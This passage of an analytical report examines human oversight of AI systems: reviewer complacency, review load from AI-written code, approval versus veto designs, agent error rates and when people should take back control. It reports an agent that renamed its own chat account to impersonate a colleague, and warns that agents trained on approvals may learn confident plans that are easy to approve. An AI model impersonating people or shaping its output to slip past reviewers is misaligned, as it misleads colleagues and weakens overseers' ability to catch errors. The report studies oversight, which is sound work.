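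*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) looked for such lapses among people who oversee AI agents. In interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, participants described checking less when they were in a hurry and when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately checked less on unimportant work, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

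The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling very confident. Many of those who missed them had run general checks throughout the task, but those checks couldn't have exposed the problem.

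A visible failure can also make people more careful afterwards. One interviewee recalled that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. The interviews did not establish how long this effect lasts. If it fades within a few days, a reviewer who sees a mistake once a week will rarely be at her most alert when the next one comes.

### Twice as many pull requests

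*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence on review load. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

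Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, roughly nine times as many went through with no human review. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company relieved the review queue mainly by sending fewer pull requests to human reviewers.

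Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts this change for busy reviewers, but some of it came from company policy. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were.

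These figures make a sudden collapse in code quality unlikely, since people would have noticed it and undone more changes. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Reviewers who approve almost everything would also produce a steady merge rate. A reversal requires someone to notice the defect, and some defects take years to surface or only make the code harder to maintain. The share of changes reversed can also fall because the total number of changes grows, and reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold.

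If quality did hold up, the AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the AI-written code may have had fewer defects, or the human comments may never have prevented many reversals. To tell these explanations apart, the company would have to plant known defects or have experts review a sample of approved changes again.

Other evidence on software review is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. At He and colleagues' company, both took the same number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with an AI closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from contributors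 with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than even those from core project members.

### When the AI gets worse

When the AI's accuracy drops, more of the answers it releases are wrong, and more of its answers fall below the confidence threshold and join the queue. The next table uses the earlier example of selective automation, which had an 85% accurate AI, an 80% accurate dermatologist and the best threshold for the two of them. It varies the AI's accuracy and keeps the threshold fixed.

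| AI accuracy | Wrong answers released, per 100 lesions | Lesions sent to review, per 100 | Average time to a reviewed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0 | 21.6 | 7 minutes |
| 85% | 4.5 | 24.3 | 11 minutes |
| 80% | 6.0 | 27.0 | 20 minutes |
| 75% | 7.6 | 29.7 | 3 hours |
| 70% | 9.1 | 32.3 | Grows without limit |

The errors rise steadily, but the waiting time increases suddenly. Adjusting the threshold to suit the weaker AI makes the queue longer. For an 80% accurate AI, the threshold that gives the best accuracy would send 34% of lesions to review, which is more than the dermatologist can handle. She would probably also be less accurate under that load, so there could be more errors than the table shows.

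Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, work out what a system should do in this position. Their model has two changing states: the number of cases $q$ with the human reviewers, and the AI's current reliability $\theta$, which switches at random between better and worse regimes. Each case arrives with a risk score $s$. The best policy sends it to a person when

$$c_{\text{auto}}(s,\theta) \ge c_h + \left[V(q+1,\theta) - V(q,\theta)\right]$$

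The left side is the expected cost of letting the AI decide. On the right, $c_h$ is the cost of a review, and the part in brackets is how much one more case in the queue adds to all future costs.

As the queue grows, the system should send only riskier cases to people. When the AI becomes less reliable, two effects compete. Letting the AI decide becomes riskier, which favours review, but a spell of poor reliability also means a fuller queue later, which favours saving the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev prove that the system should review more during such a spell, but their proof assumes that the first effect is larger.

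They also identify a limit that no threshold can remove, which is the number of cases reviewers can handle. Suppose a clinic receives 100 cases an hour, and safety requires people to review 20 of them when the AI is working well and 50 when it isn't. If the AI works badly a fifth of the time, an average of 26 cases an hour need review, and a reviewer who can handle 30 will eventually catch up. If it works badly two fifths of the time, the average is 32, and the clinic must hire someone, turn cases away or accept unsafe decisions. Even when the AI works badly only a fifth of the time, five bad hours in a row would leave a backlog of about 100 cases, which would take ten good hours to clear.

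Wang and Rachev's simulation of content moderation is less convincing than the theory, and it is poor evidence for how much an adaptive threshold saves. They report a cost of 58.4 for a fixed threshold, 27.0 for one that responds to the queue, and 26.1 for one that responds to both the queue and the AI's reliability. Severe errors fall from 41% to 4.7% and then to 2.5%. But the fixed threshold left reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 cases in the system. By the paper's own cost formulas, a fixed threshold at a risk score of 0.3 would send about 42% of cases to review and cost about 23, less than any of the three policies.

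In the model, people are also always right and never tire, a simplification that Wang and Rachev acknowledge. It matters most when the AI is unreliable, because the policy then sends more cases to people. If reviewers do tire, the best policy would probably send them fewer cases than the model suggests.

### Noticing in time

Wang and Rachev's model assumes that the AI's current reliability is always known, but a real clinic has to estimate it. In the simulation, a period of low AI reliability lasts five minutes on average, during which about 50 cases arrive. That is too few to detect most such periods from the AI's mistakes.

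The review rate is often the quickest sign that the AI's accuracy has changed, because the clinic can measure it without knowing the correct answers. In the table above, it rises from 24% to 27% when the AI's accuracy falls from 85% to 80%. The clinic would need about 1,600 lesions, or 16 hours of work, to have an 80% chance of noticing that rise with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

However, the review rate rises only if the AI has low confidence in its new mistakes. Suppose a new camera makes the AI wrong on five more lesions in every 100, and its confidence in those answers is as high as in its right ones. The review rate then stays at 24% and the queue looks normal, but the number of wrong answers released rises from 4.5 to 8.7 per 100 lesions. Wang and Rachev suggest statistical tests that compare new inputs with old ones, which might detect the new camera but wouldn't show whether the AI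 had become less accurate.

To find confident mistakes, the clinic has to check a random sample of the answers it released without review. It would need about 140 answers for the same 80% chance of noticing the change. At three an hour, this takes 47 hours, and if the same dermatologist does the checking, the average time to a decision rises from 11 minutes to 22. She also misjudges a fifth of lesions, so a reliable check would need biopsies or a second opinion.

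The clinic also needs to monitor its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues list several warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, review time doesn't increase for more complex work, or people disagree with the AI less and less. Disagreement may also fall because the AI has improved. The clinic can plant errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, since attentive reviewers should catch them however good the AI has become. The planted errors need to be as hard to spot as the AI's real mistakes, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment would have done well on a test made up of visible failures.

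## Should the AI wait for approval, or act unless someone stops it?

Approval and veto lead to the same decisions if a person reviews every action in time and reviews it equally well under both architectures. They differ when nobody responds, because the AI then acts under veto but not under approval.

### When nobody responds

Suppose the clinic's AI proposes 100 surgery bookings a day, 95 of them right, and the dermatologist reviews 80 before the deadline. On average, 19 of the 20 she doesn't review are right and one is wrong. If bookings need her approval, 19 patients go without a booking they need, at least for that day. If bookings go ahead unless she vetoes them, one patient is booked for unnecessary surgery. Approval is the better default only if that one wrong booking does more harm than the 19 missed ones combined.

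In general, let $p$ be the chance that the AI's action is right, $W$ the harm of a wrong action and $M$ the cost of missing a right one. Approval is better when

$$(1-p)W > pM \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{W}{M} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

| AI's actions that are right | Approval is better if a wrong action is worse than a missed right one by a factor of more than |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
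| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A better AI therefore favours veto, except for actions that could do enormous harm.

If nobody reviews a share $u$ of the cases in time, the expected loss per case under veto exceeds the loss under approval by

$$u\left[(1-p)W - pM\right]$$

The share $u$ changes the size of this difference but not its sign. If the dermatologist failed to reach 60 bookings instead of 20, 57 would be right and 3 wrong, which is the same ratio. A clinic can therefore choose its default without knowing how long its queues will be, although a bad choice does more harm when queues are longer.

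The calculation should use the AI's accuracy on the cases that nobody reviews, which may be lower than its overall accuracy if difficult cases take longer to review. If the AI is right on only 85% of those cases, the break-even falls from 19 to less than 6.

The result can also change if people review differently under the two architectures. Suppose a wrong booking does 10 units of harm and a missed one does 1. Out of 1,000 bookings, the dermatologist fails to reach 100, of which 5 are wrong. Veto lets those 5 through, which does 50 units of harm, and approval blocks the 95 right ones, which does 95, so veto is better if she reviews equally well under both. But suppose she catches 80% of wrong bookings when she has to sign each one, and only 60% when she can let them pass by staying silent. The 900 bookings she reviews include 45 wrong ones, so veto lets through 9 more of these than approval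 does. That adds 90 units of harm under veto, and approval is better overall. Having to sign hundreds of bookings could instead make her sign without looking, which would favor veto.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) recommends requiring human approval for separate actions with a long time between decisions, such as planning a trajectory. It recommends having a human supervise the AI, with the power to intervene, where human decisions may be too slow. But if people can rarely respond in time, an AI that waits for approval will rarely act, and one that acts unless vetoed will be effectively unsupervised.

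When there are only seconds to react, it may be better to let the human act and give the machine the power to override. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter jets, lets the pilot fly and takes over only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Hobbs and Li, it has saved 13 pilots.

### How much of the outcome the person determines

ResQu, the responsibility model of Douer and Meyer, leaves out time, so it gives approval and veto the same result. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. Under both architectures, the operator combines the system's classification with her own information to decide whether to attack. The architectures differ only in whether she has to act to start the attack or to stop it.

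The model defines the human's share of responsibility as

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

where $Y$ is the AI's classification, $Z$ is what finally happens, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The denominator is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the AI's classification, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the classification settles the outcome, the human's share is zero.

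Suppose an AI recommends surgery for half of all patients, and the dermatologist overrules 5% of its recommendations for surgery and 5% of those against it. Her share is 29%. If she overrules 1% of each, her share is 8%.

How often she should overrule the AI depends mainly on whether she or the AI is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. Douer and Meyer measure this ability with $d'$, as Berger and colleagues did for telling good advice from bad. Her share falls below 20% once the AI's $d'$ is more than twice hers, and is close to zero above three times. For a dermatologist who would be right on 70% of lesions by herself, the share falls to 20% when the AI is right on about 85%, if neither leans towards one answer. When the two have the same $d'$, her share is 40 to 60% if both are good at the task and 60 to 80% if both are poor.

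These figures are for a perfectly rational person who knows how good the AI is, has information that the AI lacks, and agrees with the AI's designers on how bad each kind of error is. If she strongly disagrees with them, she has reason to overrule even a much better AI. With an AI whose $d'$ is three times hers, such disagreement can raise her share from under 10% to between 40 and 50%.

A high share doesn't prove that oversight is good, since someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would score 100%. A low share can come from careful checking that finds few mistakes. But in the model, an organisation can't make a person more influential just by replacing veto with approval. She also needs information of her own, or better judgement.

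### Errors over a hundred steps

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, so a small error rate per action adds up. If each step is right 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps contains at least one error 63% of the time. A reviewer who checks every step and catches 80% of errors cuts this to 18%, and one who catches 40% cuts it to 45%. With an error rate of $e$ per step, a catch rate of $c$ and $n$ steps, the chance that at least one error gets through is

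$$1 - \left[1 - e(1-c)\right]^n$$

| Steps | No review | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% | 18% |
| 500 | 99% | 95% | 63% |

To get the chance down to 5% for 100 steps, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% of errors.

These figures assume that errors are independent and equally serious. If errors come in bursts, the same number of errors affects fewer tasks. Suppose each burst contains five errors and one step in 500 starts a burst. The agent still makes about one error per 100 steps, but only about 18% of 100-step tasks contain any. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would notice at least one error in 92% of bursts, and could then stop the agent before it did more damage.

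Some errors also matter more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the failure.

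The same study traced the original error in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of two thirds of the run later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and a sample of failed runs can't show how often agents recover from early errors. Still, the results suggest that checking the plan near the start is more useful than doing the same check near the end.

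### When to take back control

If one error makes others more likely, a supervisor can treat it as a warning and take over for a while. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) simulates a project that switches between an AI agent working alone and a person directing the work with the AI's help. While directing, the person chooses how much effort to spend on checking.

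Two kinds of incident can occur: false beliefs about the project and invalid actions. The rate of incidents of kind $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \left(1-e_t\right)E_i(t)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a constant background rate, $E_i(t)$ is the extra risk from earlier incidents of both kinds, which fades with time, and $e_t$ is the checking effort, from 0 to 1. This is a version of a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Checking reduces only the extra risk, so some incidents happen however careful the person is.

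Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a policy that balances project quality against risk, the cost of human work and a penalty for each handover. In their example, the policy was more likely to hand control to the human after incidents and back to the AI after quiet spells. It scored better than leaving the AI in charge throughout and, by a smaller margin, better than leaving the human in charge.

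The next table shows how much of the time the human was in control when the project started with the AI in charge.

| How strongly incidents trigger others | Human control 25% cheaper | Baseline cost | Human control 25% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 2.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Baseline | 76.0% | 46.4% | 13.7% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 86.5% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

(The cost is the fixed cost of human control, not the cost of checking effort.)

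The cost of human control matters most in the middle row, where going from the lowest cost to the highest raises the average number of incidents per project from 5.1 to 6.2, and the chance of a burst of three or more from 37% to 57%. It matters less in the other rows because a person can't prevent much when incidents rarely trigger others, and is worth having even at the higher cost when they often do.

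The percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about the drawbacks and benefits of checking. The evidence that real incidents cluster is preliminary. In one of two exploratory analyses, Yan and colleagues found that knowing about earlier incidents helped predict later ones in 78 sessions with coding agents, but those sessions contained only 52 incidents.

The simulated supervisor also learns of every incident immediately. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a problem was flagged in only 31% of the failed runs, so a real supervisor would often take over late or not at all. Yan and colleagues suggest that such delays could make it better to keep a person in control for longer.

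### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 86 systems, found that 68% of deployed agents ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. An agent that is 99% accurate per step makes at least one error in about 10% of 10-step runs. The survey's respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks. Agents have also improved a great deal since then, so organisations may well allow more steps now.

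Longer tasks still tend to need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. In the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier assessed whether tasks succeeded, and the analysis excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without help, since a researcher may step in to correct a mistake or to change what she wants.

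The best evidence on approval comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve without checking.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and once in each session the text of a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If a reviewer caught 13.6% of errors in the 100-step example, the chance of at least one error getting through would fall from 63% to 58%.

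The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also sells the product and built the automated check, and it doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. If that happened often, the check's results would be less impressive. But even if the comparison makes the check look better than it is, the testers did very poorly.

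Many users have stopped giving approval case by case. Anthropic reports that 62% had either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. In August 2026, the company made the automated check the default for most individual and team plans. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and it allows the rest. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

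### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Constant requests for approval tire people, and someone who rarely does the underlying work may lose the skill to judge it. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work when training an agent, tired reviewers may teach it to produce confident, simple plans that are easy to approve.

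Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions partway through a plan while keeping track of it. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

Their evidence is stronger for fatigue than for lasting loss of skill. The testers' refusal rate fell within a single session, but much of the evidence on skill loss comes from developers' accounts of their own experience or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

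Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to save the reviewer's attention for decisions that need it:

- Bounded autonomy sets out in advance what the agent may do without asking.
- Batch review lets the agent finish a logical unit of work, then shows the reviewer all the changes together.
- Action gating requires explicit verification before a consequential step, and may offer the reviewer several options to choose from.

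To protect skills, they also recommend rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI.

Anthropic's data give some support for reviewing larger units. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. But rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, and approving one doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

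Reviewing only irreversible actions saves far more work. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 steps are irreversible and each is wrong 1% of the time. Without review, the chance of at least one irreversible error is 4.9%. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors cuts this to 1.0%, with 5 reviews instead of 100. But if the reviewer catches only 17%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, the chance falls only to 4.1%. Asking less often isn't enough if people still approve without checking, so the review has to require some work from them, such as stating which files a command will delete.

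Such a rule would also miss some harmful actions. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" could have changed the name back, so a check for irreversible actions would have let the renaming through. An irreversible step can also look sensible to someone who doesn't know that it is based on an earlier mistake.

*HERA* (2026), which assesses an AI agent that measures quantum devices, describes a way to combine approval and veto. At first, the agent writes each measurement command and a person runs it. The person can then grant the agent autonomy, which takes effect only if the equipment passes a list of safety checks. Some operations still need consent, and others are banned. The person can interrupt the agent or withdraw its autonomy at any time. If the agent identifies a safety concern, it stops and goes back to waiting for approval.

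The equipment's software also rejects any setting outside fixed safety limits before the hardware moves, and the agent never changes those limits. Claude Code offers similar protection with a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. These limits reduce the harm from a wrong action even when nobody is watching, which lowers $W$ and makes veto the better default for more of the agent's work.

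## What do experiments find when the AI is better, worse or wrong?

Most experiments that compare a person, an AI and the two together have tested AI as advisor. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are therefore well suited to testing the models of AI as advisor, but they provide little evidence about the other architectures.

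### Who was better to begin with

The experiments scored people on different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
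| Human with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with an AI than without one, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the human was better than the AI, the pair did better than the human alone, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone.

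In one of the experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying bird images were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

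Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but the pattern could arise even if they aren't. With the average acceptance rates from *Beyond AI advice*, the formula for AI as advisor predicts 81.3% accuracy for the birds and 63.2% for the hotel reviews, a tiny gain for the birds and a large loss for the reviews. People who keep most of their own answers end up near their own accuracy, which was higher than the AI's for the birds and lower for the reviews.

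Equal skill at judging advice can't explain the full 90%, though. If errors were independent, exactly one of the person and the AI was right on about 36% of the birds, and people must have chosen the right answer in 86% of those cases. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation shows that exactly one was right in 48% of cases, and that people chose correctly in about 60% of those. Always siding with the AI would have given them the right answer in 69%. So people classifying birds seem to have judged the advice much better, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

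Results varied widely between experiments, and the relative skill of the human and the AI explains only part of that variation. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no reliable difference on average, but the type of task did matter. The pair performed worse when people chose among fixed options (−0.27), and showed no clear gain or loss when they produced open-ended content such as text or images (+0.19, interval −0.09 to 0.48). Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

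These systems are all at least three years old. If AI has since become better than people at more tasks, more tasks now belong in the group where the human-AI pair did worse than the AI alone.

People can perform worse with a weak AI than with no AI. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) reviewed human-factors experiments on automated aids such as warning systems, and found that aids less than about 70% reliable tended to hurt performance. The advisor formula gives the same 70% threshold for a person who is right 80% of the time, but the match is partly luck, because the formula's threshold rises with the person's accuracy. An organisation that used 70% as a fixed standard could therefore reject an AI that would help its novices and buy one that would hold back its experts.

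### Quiz teams that beat their AIs

The quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel*, from May 2026, doesn't fit the pattern in the meta-analysis. It involved 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, and 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are newer than the systems in the meta-analysis but well behind the models of 2026. On one type of question, a team of up to three players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence levels and explanations, then gave a final answer.

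| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on every question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than someone who always knew which agent to believe, even though the meta-analysis would suggest a loss because the agents were better than the players. The players rarely overruled the AI, with only 7.7% of final answers differing from both agents' answers.

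Two features of the game probably helped. First, on about half of the questions, the players had no answer or weren't confident in one, and on those questions they took an AI's answer 96% of the time. A dermatologist choosing between "benign" and "malignant" always has an answer to defend, even if it is wrong. Second, the questions were open-ended. Two judges who are both wrong about the name of a composer will usually name different ones, so agreement is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct than it is on a yes-or-no question. When teams cited the agents' agreement as their reason for changing an answer, they were right every time.

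The organisers also had the questions written so that people and AI would struggle with different ones, which few workplaces can arrange. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to about 80%, so the best agent alone may have come close to the teams' accuracy. An organisation that could identify that agent in advance might have gained little by adding the players.

Even these teams made poor use of some advice. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The reported overall rate of missed help, 3.9%, may be too low, because teams switched only 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer. The 3.9% might be a share of all questions rather than of those where the advice could have helped.

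On another type of question, an agent could answer for the team without asking, and a wrong answer cost points. The players could prevent this only by muting the agent beforehand for the rest of the game, which resembles vetoing all its future answers. Agents were wrong on 29.4% of the answers they gave this way, compared with 20.0% for players. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, and together they achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

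However, the teams timed their muting poorly. They muted the agent too late in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points. When they muted it too early, they were early by an average of almost ten questions out of twenty. Such errors are to be expected when people have to estimate an AI's accuracy from a few answers, since an agent that is right 70% of the time still gets its first two answers wrong in about one game out of eleven.

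### When the advice is wrong

People's average accuracy combines cases the AI gets right with cases it gets wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment that separated the two. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed 10 historical intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others.

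Every participant saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions: no AI, an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. (These figures compare concern ratings with and without AI, so they aren't shares of cases judged correctly.)

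The harm occurred with patients whom participants assessed well by themselves but the algorithm struggled with. The models treat this low error correlation as ideal for complementarity. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for such a patient, they rated emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies. They accepted wrong advice so often that there was little benefit from the human and the AI making different mistakes.

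Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the explanatory data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Follow-up analyses by Morey and colleagues suggest that participants couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The team doesn't think participants were lazy or had handed the decision to the AI.

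An average can hide this completely. Take the middle of each range, a 60% gain and a 108% loss, and suppose for simplicity that every prediction is either very good or very misleading. If one prediction in ten is misleading, the average change is

$$0.9 \times 60\% - 0.1 \times 108\% \approx 43\%$$

This average stays positive until about 36% of predictions are misleading. It also gives each patient equal weight, although missing one emergency may do more harm than better ratings of several stable patients can offset. A hospital that looked only at the average would still conclude that the AI was a great success.

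Because the researchers chose the cases, the experiment measured how much harm a misleading prediction does, but not how often one occurs. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do. No lives depended on the answers, and participants couldn't examine the patient as a nurse on a ward can. But the effect is unlikely to be noise, given the size of the loss and the large sample.

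The experiment also relied on cases with a known outcome. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study about treating sepsis, points out that unsafe recommendations are harder to identify without one, because an AI that improves on current practice will sometimes recommend what clinicians wouldn't have done. The study's unsafe recommendations were ones that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists checked them. A doctor who rejects everything unusual would avoid the AI's strangest mistakes but lose much of the benefit of a better AI.

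The full paper on the nursing experiment, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), sets out a procedure for testing an AI before an organisation deploys it. It has two requirements:

- **Test people and the AI together.** The AI's own accuracy doesn't show how its predictions will change what people do.
- **Test a range of difficult cases.** These should include cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and the evaluators should look at the results for each group separately.

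Morey and colleagues add that fixing the failures found in such tests isn't enough, since no test will find all of them. People also need help to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will manage this.

Users can be wrong about whether an AI helps them, so asking them can't replace a test. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

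### Answering first or looking first

The nursing students saw the AI's prediction along with the patient's data. If they had rated each patient first, they would at least have recorded their correct judgements of the easy cases before a wrong prediction could change them.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's findings to 19 veterinary radiologists, who were looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the findings straight away, and others recorded a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With only 19 participants, the experiment can't show how large the effect is in general.

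In signal detection terms, answering first moved the radiologists' cut-off for accepting advice but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that helps should depend on how accurate the AI is. The next table uses the example of the dermatologist who is right 80% of the time and has average ability to judge advice. It assumes that she is neutral towards advice when she sees it before answering (accepting 59% of correct advice and 41% of wrong advice), and as reluctant as the average person in *Beyond AI advice* when she answers first (accepting 34% and 20%).

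| AI accuracy | She sees the AI's answer first | She answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| 78% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Answering first protects her when the AI is weak, but she loses almost three points when it is strong. The size of the shift towards reluctance is an assumption, but a shift of any size would help with a weak enough AI and hurt with a strong enough one.

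This may be why no single order works best everywhere. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) compared protocols for combining doctors with AI and found that the best one differed between MRI, X-ray, endoscopy and ECG. The formula would predict this if the AI's advantage over the doctors also differed between these tests. But the tests differ in many other ways, such as how long a doctor spends on each case.

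An organisation may still want people to answer first because it needs a record of their independent judgements to measure error correlation.

### A better AI and less effort

The formula for AI as advisor assumes that the person puts the same effort into each case however good the AI is. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people try less. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers.

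The experiment randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right 75% of the time, one that was right 85% of the time, or one that was practically perfect. Each AI group read a description of how accurate its AI was and had eight practice rounds with feedback. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Prediction of the advisor formula | Time per application |
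|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | | 20 seconds |
| 75% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 30 seconds |
| 85% | 74.4% | 78.1% | 19 seconds |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 81.7% | 19 seconds |

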